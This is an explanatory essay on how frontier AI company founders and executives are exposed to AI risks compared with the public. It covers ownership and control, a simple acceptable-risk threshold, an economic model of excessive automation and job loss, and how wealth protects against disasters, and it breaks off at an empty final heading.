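# AI company decision-makers and the public: unequal exposure to AI risks and its effect on incentives

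## Background: who decides, who is exposed, and the argument

Frontier AI companies are the few firms that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The best known in the United States are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. At each company, a small group of people decides what to build, how long to test it and when to release it. They stand to gain a great deal if the technology succeeds, but if it fails badly, much of the harm could fall on people who had no say in the decision and less to gain from it. Researchers in economics, law and AI policy therefore ask whether companies run risks that the public would refuse, and whether governments should step in if they do.

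### What decision-makers and the public hold

The decision-makers are the founders, chief executives, directors, controlling investors and senior researchers who can decide whether to build or release an AI system. Not all of them are large shareholders, because ownership and control of a company are often separate.

Anthropic is the best documented case because it went public in November 2026 and had to disclose its ownership. Its seven co-founders together own about 10 percent of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Each founder holds 241 to 245 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Their control comes instead from a single special share that they hold jointly, which has 50.1 percent of the votes and no claim on profits,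 as Lichtenberg (2026) described in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion at the offer price but would not reduce their control of the company.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and its trustees have no financial interest in the company, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. However, the commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the rules as letting founders and employees together overrule the Trust. By contrast, Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than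 $100 billion, mostly or wholly without votes, though they presumably have leverage as suppliers of the computing power it needs.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, holds no direct equity in the company. Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*, reported that Altman has only a "tiny, tiny sliver" through an old investment and regrets not having taken stock. His reported salary is about $76,000 a year, while his co-founder Greg Brockman's stake was worth nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*. Altman still has something to gain from the job. When an interviewer asked whether he did it for power, he said this "would be closer to true", and that he wanted the most impactful job in the world and to leave a mark. His fortune lies in outside firms, some of which have struck lucrative deals with OpenAI,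 according to Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line*.

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation oversees Altman. It appoints every director of the for-profit company, but Altman also sits on the Foundation's own board, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation's interest in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Foundation therefore also gains when the company's value rises, although the money belongs to the charity and not to its directors. Employees and investors own around 47 percent of the company. Under the old structure, any profit above 100 times the value of an investor's original holding would have gone to the non-profit, but the 2025 restructuring removed that cap, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*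 explains.

Musk has both control of SpaceX and a large financial stake in it. He controlled roughly 85 percent of the votes before the company went public, according to Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company*. His pay shows that salary can be a poor guide to a person's stake in these firms. SpaceX paid him $54,080 in 2025, while he stood to gain billions from his shares, according to CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*.

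Members of the public own far fewer of the shares and have almost no control. Anyone can buy Anthropic's ordinary shares, and some people will own a few through index funds without choosing to. The analytics firm Intropic expects these funds to buy up to 30 percent of the shares on offer by the end of 2026. But Anthropic told buyers in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote.

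A government could also hold shares on the public's behalf. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*, relayed a report that OpenAI had suggested such a stake, worth roughly $42.6 billion. If the government divided it equally among some 340 million Americans, each would hold about $125, and people in other countries would hold nothing. New medicines and cheaper services would also reach people who own no stock, and may well be worth far more to them than $125. The public could lose their jobs, savings and health, and in the worst case both they and the decision-makers could lose their lives.

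### Why a cost to outsiders need not involve moral hazard

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who did not choose it and is not reflected in its price. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) uses cars as an example. A dangerous car can hurt pedestrians and other drivers as well as its occupants. Buyers who know about the danger will pay less for the car, so its maker has a commercial reason to protect them. Pedestrians are not buying the car, so sales do not depend on their safety, and the maker will tend to spend less on protecting them than their safety is worth to society.

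Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to AI in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of evidence written for governments with input from over 100 experts. They wrote that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. Their example is an AI system that lets users create intimate images of people without consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not included in the developer's production costs. They add that competition can make matters worse, because a company that delays a release for further testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival. Difficulty getting compensation can also worsen the problem. Victims may struggle to get it because responsibility is spread over model developers, application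 builders, deployers and users, and companies keep much of the relevant information private.

This argument gives a reason to expect too little safety spending, but it does not measure that spending. Bengio and colleagues wrote only that market dynamics "may" produce the mismatch. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), acknowledged a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. It also noted an incentive to invest in safety, since companies that release risky models could lose their users' trust.

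Moral hazard is narrower than an externality. It means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. Some protection must shift the decision-maker's own loss to another party, and the decision-maker must become less careful as a result. An externality requires neither condition. The *International AI Safety Report* described how an AI company could become so important to the economy or national security that it is protected from failure, and then cut corners on safety. The report called the evidence for this effect mixed.

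Data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, can create both an externality and moral hazard. Faivre and Cen (2026) noted in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that data centres strain local electricity supplies and that local taxpayers often finance the upgrades. This is an externality, and it would exist even if nobody protected the AI company from losses. If an operator reserves more electricity than it uses, the utility will have built for the larger amount and may, if its regulator agrees, recover the cost from its other customers. Moral hazard arises when an operator reserves too much *because* others will pay for the surplus. Ohio's regulator has responded by requiring large data centres to pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, whether or not they use it.

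Moral hazard and externality differ most clearly in a disaster that kills everyone. A founder who caused it would die too, and no insurer or government could take over that loss, so there is no moral hazard in the strict sense. The externality is still as large as possible, because the founder's decision also kills everyone else.

### What exposure consists of

Exposure is what a person stands to gain if a risky project succeeds and to lose if it fails, after any protection that person has. It depends on four quantities:

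- the person's share of the gain;
- the chance that a failure reaches this person;
- the size of the loss if it does;
- the part of the loss that the person can recover, for instance through savings, insurance or a new job.

The last three combine into one number. If a failure reaches someone with probability *q*, costs them *L*, and leaves them able to recover a fraction *r* of it, their expected loss from a failure is H = q × L × (1 − r). A worker who is certain to lose 10 but can recover half has H = 5. So does a worker who has an even chance of losing 10 for good. (The second worker may well feel worse off. The formula ignores any special dislike of large losses.)

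Exposure is separate from beliefs about the risk. Two founders with identical shareholdings may reach opposite decisions only because one puts the probability of disaster at 2 percent and the other at 20 percent. Having money at stake might itself lower a founder's estimate, which psychologists call self-serving bias, but the stakes would then affect the decision by changing that estimate.

Concern for others is not part of exposure either. On the day of the share sale, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace the training and release of AI systems and said "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. However much one trusts this promise, it describes what Amodei says he will care about, and making it did not change how much he would gain or lose on his shares.

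These distinctions matter because each problem would need its own remedy. Better evidence about the danger could correct a mistaken estimate, but ownership would stay concentrated unless the shares were spread more widely.

### The acceptable-risk threshold

Suppose that a project either succeeds, and brings a person a gain B, or fails, and costs that person a loss H. Call the probability of failure *p*. On average the person receives (1 − p) × B − p × H from going ahead. This is above zero whenever

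p < B / (B + H).

The right-hand side is the person's acceptable-risk threshold, the highest probability of failure at which going ahead still benefits them on balance. Three hypothetical people illustrate how the threshold varies.

| Person | Gain B | Loss H | Threshold | Average result if p = 5% | Average result if p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 10 | 10 | 50% | +9.0 | +6.0 |
| Citizen who can recover nothing | 1 | 10 | 9% | +0.45 | −1.2 |
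| Citizen who can recover half the loss | 1 | 5 | 17% | +0.70 | −0.2 |

At a 5 percent risk of failure, all three want the project to go ahead. At 20 percent, both citizens would stop it, but the founder still wants it by a wide margin. **The founder and the citizen who can recover nothing lose the same amount if the project fails, so the gap between the highest risks they would accept, 50 and 9 percent, comes entirely from the difference in what they stand to gain.** A boss who bears the full consequences of failure can therefore still rationally accept a risk several times higher than other people would. This is easy to miss because complaints about reckless companies tend to focus on bosses who escape the consequences.

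The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H. Someone with 100 to gain and 100 to lose has the same 50 percent threshold as the founder, so being rich does not by itself raise the threshold.

Concern for others lowers the founder's threshold. If he counts the gains and losses of one unprotected citizen as fully as his own, B becomes 11 and H becomes 20, and his threshold falls to 35 percent. If he counts a hundred such citizens, it falls to just under 10 percent. The limiting case is a social planner, the imagined decision-maker in economic models who counts everyone's gains and losses.

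The formula leaves a lot out. It measures B and H in welfare, not dollars, and nobody knows how to convert a founder's $20 billion into welfare. Altman, for one, says there is no more "stuff" he wants. The formula allows only two outcomes. It also assumes nothing happens if the person declines, which is false if a rival would build the same system anyway.

Companies set limits on the risk they will accept, often implicitly through their policies. According to Bengio and colleagues, some describe their tolerance in terms of the risk a new model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. But they found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. People whose threshold might be 9 percent therefore currently have no regular way to check a decision by people whose threshold might be 50 percent.

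### The argument in numbered premises

A participant in a 2026 survey of 272 experts put the worry in a few words: "privatized profits but socialized harms". The comment, which appears anonymously in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is one person's view and not a finding of the panel. Its author reasoned that developers could earn trillions of dollars from AI that automates the whole economy, that AI this powerful might also cause human extinction, and that no court could then hold them liable. The result, on this view, is that developers rush and spend too little on safety. Spelled out in full, the argument runs as follows:

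1. Decision-makers capture a large share of the gain from frontier AI.
2. They bear a small share of the loss if it goes wrong.
3. This difference affects what they decide.
4. Competition, law and conscience do not correct it.
5. Therefore, companies take more risk than the public would accept.
6. Therefore, rules from outside the companies are justified.

Premise 2 can mean that decision-makers lose less than other individuals, or that their losses are a small share of the total harm. Layoffs can fit the first meaning, since a founder may lose nothing while a worker loses a career. Extinction fits only the second, because the founder loses as much as anyone else, but that is one life out of some eight billion. Accepting the premise in the second sense therefore doesn't mean accepting it in the first.

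Premise 3 is about motivation. People can have a financial reason to do something and not act on it, so a list of shareholdings cannot establish the premise.

Premise 4 covers three possible corrections, and the argument holds only if all of them fall short. Customers might punish unsafe companies. Courts might make companies pay for the harm they cause, unless the damage exceeds everything a company owns (lawyers call such a company judgment-proof). Founders might also refuse to impose on others a risk that would be worth taking for themselves.

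The conclusion in (5) also depends on the actual size of the risk. With the numbers in the table, the founder and the unprotected citizen disagree only if the probability of failure is between 9 and 50 percent. Both would go ahead below that range and stop above it. Members of the public can also disagree with one another, as the two citizens' different thresholds illustrate.

(6) follows from (5) only if outside rules would reduce the excess risk and their benefits would outweigh their drawbacks. A regulator may know less than the company does, and a rule that binds one company may let another take the lead. Someone can therefore accept (5) and still reject a particular law.

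## Job loss: who saves and who pays

When AI replaces workers, a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic sells the system, and an employer, usually a different company in a different industry, decides whether to use it in place of staff. The workers lose their wages or are never hired. The first two premises of the argument, that decision-makers capture much of the gain and bear little of the loss, could therefore be true of developers or employers but not both.

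Executives at companies that sell AI and companies that use it have forecast heavy job losses. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Amodei, whose company sells AI, has warned of disruption that is "unusually painful", and broader and faster than earlier technological shocks. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) quotes both men. Neither is a neutral forecaster, since Dorsey was defending layoffs and Amodei's company benefits if customers believe AI can do most jobs. But if they are right, neither could claim that he did not foresee the job losses.

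One person can belong to more than one of the three parties. An accountant with a retirement fund owns a small stake in the companies that sell AI and in the companies that might use it to replace accountants. How much that stake would offset a lost salary depends on its size.

### Who owns the shares

The richest 1 percent of American households held 50.9 percent of corporate shares and mutual funds in the second quarter of 2026, and the poorer half held 0.6 percent, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). Those are the latest official figures, which the Federal Reserve updated in September. For the households in between, the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) gives a figure one quarter older. Households between the middle and the top tenth held 11.6 percent, down from 17.2 percent in 1989. The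 same edition put the bottom half at 1.1 percent, which leaves about 87 percent for the richest tenth. (The 1.1 and 0.6 percent come from different editions, so the difference need not mean that poorer households sold shares.)

According to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts*, the figures include companies not listed on a stock exchange, so a founder's stake counts even before the company goes public. But they cover every industry, not just AI.

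According to the Spokesman-Review's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%*, the top 1 percent are about 1.4 million households with at least $12 million each, and the bottom half are 67.7 million households with less than $264,000 each. If AI added $1 trillion to the value of the shares that American households own, in proportion to what they hold now, the average household in the top 1 percent would gain about $360,000. The average household in the bottom half would gain about $90, or $160 on the older figure. For someone earning $50,000 a year, $90 is roughly four hours' pay, so owning shares does almost nothing to insure that person against losing their job.

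Stocks made up a record 33 percent of American household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 percent at the peak of the internet boom in 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). A rally in AI companies therefore enriches households more than it once would have, and a crash would cost them more, though most of the gains and losses would go to the wealthiest households.

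This evidence supports the first premise for shareholders as a class, but less so for the decision-makers, because hardly any of those 1.4 million households have a say in what an AI company builds. Shares also pay off only if profits hold up, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that automation can erode profits.

### Why competing firms automate too much

The model has N equal firms in one industry. A worker costs *w* per task and AI costs *c*, so replacing the worker saves s = w − c. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and each further task is harder to fit AI to. A firm that has automated a fraction α of its tasks pays kα to integrate the next one, where *k* measures how quickly the difficulty grows.

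Workers are also customers, and here the trouble starts. A displaced worker recovers a fraction η of the old wage through a new job or benefits. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore costs the industry

ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w

in lost sales. But the firm that cut the job does not lose all of ℓ. Its former worker was a customer of the whole industry, and with N equal firms each of them loses ℓ/N. If one of five restaurant chains dismisses a cashier who used to eat out, four-fifths of the lost meals would have been at the other four chains.

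A firm goes on automating until the saving on the next task no longer covers the cost of integrating it plus the firm's own lost sales. That point is

α = (s − ℓ/N) / k.

Now suppose that all N firms could bind themselves to a common rate. Each would then suffer from everyone's layoffs as well as its own, and would count the full ℓ. The rate that earns them the highest total profit is

α = (s − ℓ) / k.

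If the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.3, s is 0.7. If workers spend half their income in the industry (λ = 0.5) and recover 30 percent of a lost wage (η = 0.3), ℓ is 0.35. Five competing firms each count only a fifth of ℓ, or 0.07, so with k = 1 they automate 63 percent of their tasks. Under a binding agreement, they would automate 35 percent.

In this model, each of the five firms earns most at 63 percent automation whatever its rivals do, so knowing their plans in advance would not change its choice. A monopolist would choose 35 percent, because all the lost customers would be its own, and an industry with a great many small firms would approach 70 percent. Over-automation in the model is therefore worst in fragmented industries.

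### What owners and workers end up with

The same numbers show who gains. Every figure in the table below is per job, with the original wage equal to 1.

| | No automation | Agreed rate | Competitive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated | 0% | 35% | 63% |
| Workers' income | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Change in owners' profit | 0 | +0.06 | +0.02 |
| Payments for AI | 0 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

When automation rises from 35 to 63 percent, workers lose another fifth of the original wage, and owners give up about two-thirds of the profit they could have had. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that over-automation is a waste that harms both groups rather than a transfer from workers to owners.

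The owners in this example still end up slightly better off than they would with no automation at all, while workers lose 44 percent of their income. The first 35 percent of automation raises profits at the workers' expense, and only the excess beyond that point lowers profits.

Owners can end up worse off when AI is only slightly cheaper than workers. If AI cost 0.8 and took no effort to integrate, all five firms would replace all their workers, and each would earn 0.15 less per job than if none had. If AI cost nothing and the integration effort, k, were back at 1, owners would gain 0.17 per job and workers would lose 0.65. So the claim that owners suffer too becomes less reassuring as AI gets cheaper.

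The model leaves out the AI developer and treats the price of AI only as a cost to the employer. If that money goes to a developer, the developer's revenue is 80 percent higher at the competitive rate than at the agreed rate. **The seller of AI therefore gains from the excess that hurts both employers and their workers.** The developer must pay for chips and electricity out of that revenue, and rivalry between developers could push the price down. Still, in this example the first premise fits the companies that sell AI better than the companies that buy it.

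### Why a tax on automation works in the model and a basic income does not

A policy can change the automation rate only if it changes what a firm gains from automating one more task. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas judge each proposal by whether it does.

An automation tax passes this test. It is a Pigouvian tax, which means it equals the cost an activity imposes on others. Here that cost is the share of lost sales that falls on rivals, ℓ × (1 − 1/N), or 0.28 per automated task in the example. Each firm already bears 0.07, so with the tax it faces the full 0.35 and stops automating at 35 percent.

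A universal basic income does not reduce automation, because everyone receives the same payment whether or not AI has taken their job. The industry sells more, but a firm gains just as much as before from replacing one more worker, so its automation rate stays at 63 percent. A tax on capital income fails for a similar reason. If the government takes a fifth of all profits, the automation rate that is most profitable for a firm before tax is still the most profitable after tax.

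Giving workers shares in their employers has a small effect. Workers spend part of their dividends in the industry, so when profits fall, each firm loses some sales and bears more of the damage. But even if the workers in the example received *all* the profits, the rate would fall only from 63 to 58 percent. A firm also would not share its profits voluntarily, because it would pay the whole cost while rivals got most of the extra sales. A voluntary agreement to limit layoffs breaks down too, because every member gains by cheating.

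To apply the tax, a government would have to observe how much each firm automates, and a tax in one country could push the work abroad. Owners and workers would also have conflicting interests in how the revenue is used. If the government returns it to the firms in lump sums, owners in the example earn 0.06, as they would at the agreed rate. If it spends the money on displaced workers, owners end up 0.04 below where they were before any automation, not counting any sales the spending brings back. Without the tax they were 0.02 above. Employers would therefore have reason to oppose the version that helps workers most, even though the paper presents the tax as a cure for waste that could benefit both sides.

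Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that they judge each policy on a single problem and that their result is not a verdict on every kind of basic income, so it is not a general ranking of policies. Someone who has lost a job may care much more about having an income than about whether the industry automated 35 or 63 percent of its tasks. Worker shares would spread the gains from AI more widely, which is a separate benefit from slowing automation.

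### What happens if the assumptions change

The result depends heavily on how quickly displaced workers find comparable jobs. If they recovered 65 percent of their old wages instead of 30, the gap between the competitive and agreed rates would fall from 28 percentage points to 14. With full recovery it would vanish. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, because most of the new spending would go to their rivals. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that past technologies often led to higher wages eventually, but they expect incomplete recovery because earlier research found that displaced workers suffer large and lasting earnings losses.

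In the basic model, owners also spend none of their profits in the industry, which is hard to reconcile with how much rich people buy. Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics estimated that the top tenth of earners accounted for nearly half of American consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025, CBS News reported. Allowing for such spending weakens the result but does not eliminate it. If owners spent half their profits within the industry, the five firms would still automate 58 percent of their tasks.

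Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at one industry understates the danger, because people who lose their jobs cut back on everything. But owners who spend their savings on houses, or invest them in new factories, also create work in other industries. A model of a single industry cannot measure how much of the money that leaves it returns as wages elsewhere.

The basic version also holds wages fixed. Displaced workers might accept lower pay, which would make replacing people less attractive. If the wage in the example fell from 1 to 0.8, firms would automate 44 percent of tasks instead of 63. But workers' total income would still fall to about 55 percent of its original level, slightly below the 56 percent with fixed wages.

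### What employment records show so far

Payroll records do not yet show anything like the losses in the example. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job displacement.

They did find a large gap among workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with their peers' employment in less exposed occupations. The gap has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. According to a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), other researchers have found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

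The 19 percent gap between occupations is not an unemployment rate or the share of young staff that employers dismissed. A company can produce the same gap without layoffs if it stops recruiting graduates, and some of the people it would have hired are presumably working elsewhere. The gap also doesn't prove that AI is the cause, since anything else that hurt the same occupations would produce a similar one. Older workers in the same jobs have fared better, which is evidence against a general slump in those occupations, though a company short of money may also stop hiring juniors first.

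Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that falling profits alongside mass layoffs would be a sign of their trap, because technology that cuts costs normally raises profits. They concede that displacement has not reached the necessary scale and describe their result as a structural vulnerability, not a diagnosis of a present crisis. Profits have instead been rising. International Business Times reported in October 2026 that the profits of the large companies in the S&P 500 index were set to rise more than 30 percent in the third quarter, with AI giants dominating the growth. This is a weak test, because the model predicts trouble among small firms that *buy* AI, and those giants mostly sell it.

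So the evidence supports a narrower version of the second premise than Dorsey's and Amodei's forecasts would. If AI is behind the gap, it has mainly hurt people early in their careers, who have had little time to save.

### What the public gains as consumers

The public may gain from cheaper goods and services even if it owns few shares. In the basic version of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, the industry produces the same amount however much it automates, so when customers have less to spend, the price drops until everything sells. Buyers save what firms lose in revenue. In the example, they save 0.22 per job, half of what workers lose in wages. The model's measure of welfare leaves out this saving because it adds up only profits and wages in money terms.

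The gain grows if AI produces more on each automated task than a human would have. In an extension of the model that assumes this, firms automate even more, since each hopes to take customers from the others, and the excess widens. But prices also fall further, and the authors acknowledge that their measure understates the real gain to consumers. They do not claim that more productive AI makes society worse off overall.

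If AI lowers prices, many people who own no stock, such as pensioners and nurses whose jobs are safe, could come out ahead. This is a serious objection to any argument that looks only at shareholdings. But lower prices do much less for people who lose their jobs. A worker who recovers only 30 percent of their old wage would need the price of everything they buy to fall by 70 percent to break even. Consumers may gain as a group while a minority bears the losses, and no market mechanism requires the winners to compensate them.

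### Whether executives' own jobs are at risk

AI could in principle do an executive's job too, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that the layoffs companies attribute to AI have so far been concentrated in customer support, operations and middle management. The senior researchers who help decide what an AI company releases may be more exposed to job loss than its chief executive, since AI already lets one software engineer do the work of several.

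Losing a job does less financial harm to someone who owns a large part of the company. Musk's salary is trivial beside his shareholding, and The Spokesman-Review reported that he became the world's first trillionaire when SpaceX began trading. If AI took over his work, he would lose the salary but keep the shares, which might rise in value. Most employees have no comparable asset to rely on when their pay stops.

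Even far smaller fortunes give a lot of protection. A household that spends $60,000 a year could live for 200 years on $12 million, the minimum wealth of the top 1 percent, without earning any interest. At the same rate of spending, the richest household in the bottom half would run out in less than five years, even if it sold everything it owned, including any home. In the exposure formula, wealth lowers H by reducing the welfare a person loses when their pay stops.

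A founder who lost their job to AI would also lose status, influence and perhaps a sense of purpose, which money does not replace. An unemployed graduate can suffer the same losses and also has to pay rent.

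## Disasters from which wealth or control gives some protection

Someone who loses a job can live on savings because the banks are open, the shops have food and the hospitals have electricity. A cyberattack on banking or the power grid could interrupt all of these at once, and an epidemic could keep their staff away. Money would still help, but less than usual. Most people would survive such a disaster, and decision-makers could fare better than the public. In the exposure formula, H = q × L × (1 − r), they might be affected less often (a lower *q*), lose less (a lower *L*) or recover more (a higher *r*).

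### Whether modern hazards reach everyone

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck argued in *Risk Society* (English translation 1992) that class matters less once a society's main problem is the hazards it produces. As Mythen (2005) summarises the reasoning in *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, some people get wealth, healthcare and jobs while others go without, but pollution, terrorism and nuclear accidents threaten everyone. Beck added that such hazards eventually harm the people who produce or profit from them, which he called a boomerang effect. If this is true of AI, a founder has a selfish reason to be careful, and decision-makers do not lose less than other individuals do.

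Dean Curran, a sociologist at the University of Calgary, replied to Beck in *Risk society and the distribution of bads* (2013) and developed his argument in *Risk Mismatches and Inequalities* (2021). He thinks Beck dismissed class based on a few unrepresentative hazards, but he builds on Beck's remark that "Risks like wealth are the object of distributions, and both constitute positions". A person's risk position is their overall advantage or disadvantage in facing all the hazards society produces, just as their class position is their advantage or disadvantage in getting goods.

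According to Curran, richer people can buy "private escape routes", such as a home in a safer place or food during a shortage. There are not enough of these for everyone, so having more money than the other people who want them matters more than how much money someone has. When the Bow River flooded Calgary, the water damaged the homes of some of the city's wealthiest residents and of much poorer people. Rents then soared because so many people needed housing, and the wealthy could afford the higher rents.

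Beck and Curran can both be right about that flood. It reached rich households, as Beck would expect, so an expensive house did not reduce *q* to zero. But those households could recover more of what they lost, so their *r* was higher. A founder may therefore be unable to avoid a disaster but still suffer much less from it than a neighbour.

The gap may be even wider between countries. *Rethinking Risk Society from the Global South* (2026) criticises Beck for describing modern hazards in terms that are too universal. Someone in a poor country may have no stake in an American AI company and fewer ways to escape a disaster its product causes.

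### Value skimmers and value surfers

Value skimmers and value surfers both gain from a risky activity, but only surfers share the losses when they come. Both may get rich while things go well, so wealth alone is not enough to tell them apart.

Curran describes a "risk mismatch" in which a group's share of the benefits exceeds its share of the damage. One of his examples is senior finance employees before the 2008 crisis, who profited as financial risk grew, whether or not the eventual owners of the assets lost money. He argues that oil and gas executives are in a similar position because they earn a great deal from fuels that warm the climate and can use the money to avoid the consequences.

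He makes a good case that oil executives gain disproportionately. His evidence that they escape the losses is much weaker, though the claim is plausible. Mining, quarrying, oil and gas provided 1.1 percent of Canadian jobs but employed 7.1 percent of the workers in the country's top 1 percent of earners in 2011. For the losses, he relies on earlier research which found that climate change hurts the poorest most. He concedes that many of the harms, such as displacement and food shortages, are hard to turn into comparable numbers, so he cannot say how large the mismatch between gains and losses is.

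The finance example also shows that a founder's acceptable risk depends on when he is paid. The acceptable-risk threshold assumes that a founder gets nothing from a project that fails. Suppose instead that a founder with 10 to gain and 10 to lose sells half his shares at full value before anyone knows how the project will turn out. He now has 5 whatever happens, so a failure leaves him 5 worse off instead of 10. His threshold rises from 50 to 67 percent, provided the cash keeps its value in the disaster.

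A founder whose fortune is still in company shares is closer to a surfer, at least financially. If the company's AI caused a catastrophe, the shares would probably lose much of their value. Each sale of shares at a good price moves the founder a little closer to being a skimmer, even if he sells only to buy a house or give to charity. (If he gives the money away, of course, he can't later use it to protect himself.)

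### A cyberattack on banks or the power grid

Curran makes a similar argument about technology companies. In *The warning signs are clear*, he describes the digital economy as deeply fragile and expects AI to make attacks on it faster and larger. In the version that Stuff published, he claims that the dominant companies keep most of the benefits and push the risks onto society. His argument is about incentives, and he does not measure what different groups would lose in an attack.

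Suppose hackers used AI to shut down several large banks for two weeks. The shutdown would freeze the founder's accounts along with everyone else's, so *q* would be about the same for him and the public. But within days, a family that spends each pay cheque as it arrives could be unable to buy food. The founder is more likely to have money elsewhere, and people who know he can repay them will lend to him or let him pay later.

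In a long power cut, a founder with a generator or a second home in another region would be more comfortable than most people, while someone who depends on an electric medical device at home could die. Here wealth reduces the initial loss, *L*, and also helps with recovery.

Founders are also exposed in ways that most people are not, because their data centres need electricity and their customers need working banks. An attack could cost a founder billions of dollars and an ordinary family a few hundred. But the threshold depends on welfare, and the few hundred dollars could easily matter more to the family than the billions do to the founder. Founders would probably be no safer from the attack itself but would suffer less and recover sooner.

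### An engineered epidemic

Someone could use AI to help design or produce a dangerous pathogen. Wealth does not make anyone immune to a virus, and a founder cannot buy a vaccine that nobody has developed yet. Beck's argument therefore looks stronger for this risk than for a cyberattack.

Between March and July 2020, people in the most deprived areas of England died of COVID-19 at roughly twice the rate of people in the least deprived areas, according to official age-adjusted figures. This was partly because many poorer people had jobs they could not do from home, lived in more crowded housing or were already in worse health.

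If wealth halved a founder's expected loss, his threshold would rise from 50 to 67 percent. This is only an illustration, because the English figures compare neighbourhoods, not billionaires with everyone else. A founder could isolate more completely than the typical resident of a well-off suburb, and he might get an earlier warning if his company's staff discovered that someone had misused its system.

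The advantage could also be smaller than it was with COVID-19. If an engineered virus spread for weeks before anyone noticed it, the founder might catch it before he had any reason to isolate. Anyone who isolates for months still depends on other people to grow food, deliver it and repair the water supply, so money protects a founder only as long as enough of those people are well and willing to work for him.

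### What is documented about private shelters

Reports about technology executives preparing for disaster draw on a mix of construction projects, old interviews and second-hand remarks. *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Harrison Dupré, 2025) collects several of these reports, each based on different evidence.

The best documented shelter belongs to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta. *Wired* reported in 2023 that he was building an underground space of about 5,000 square feet at his compound in Hawaii. Zuckerberg has confirmed that it exists but calls it a "little shelter" and denies that it is a doomsday bunker.

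Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that his preparations included guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water, gas masks and "a big patch of land in Big Sur I can fly to". Harrison Dupré presents these as supplies for a disaster caused by AI, but the quotation does not mention AI, and some of the items suit other emergencies. Potassium iodide, for example, protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine. The interview is also ten years old, so it is weak evidence of what he owns today.

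Peter Thiel, a founder of the software company Palantir, has New Zealand citizenship and a large property there, according to reports from 2017. He supposedly intends to flee there if society collapses, though this is harder to verify than the citizenship and the property. Thiel does not run a frontier AI company, so his plans are weak evidence of what the people who do run them intend.

The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book *Empire of AI* that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Sutskever may have been joking, and the remark is not evidence that anyone built a bunker.

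These examples are not a survey of AI executives, and they are better evidence of preparation than of protection. Altman's land in Big Sur helps only if he can reach it, which could be difficult if a cyberattack had grounded aircraft. His antibiotics would not work against a virus. A shelter that kept him safe for a month might be of little use in a disaster that lasted years.

Building a shelter suggests that the owner thinks a disaster could reach him, but it is not strong evidence that he considers a disaster likely, because shelters are cheap for people this rich. A $100 million shelter costs someone with $20 billion 0.5 percent of his fortune. For someone with $200,000, the same proportion is $1,000, about what a cautious household might spend on emergency supplies.

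### How much a shelter changes the decision

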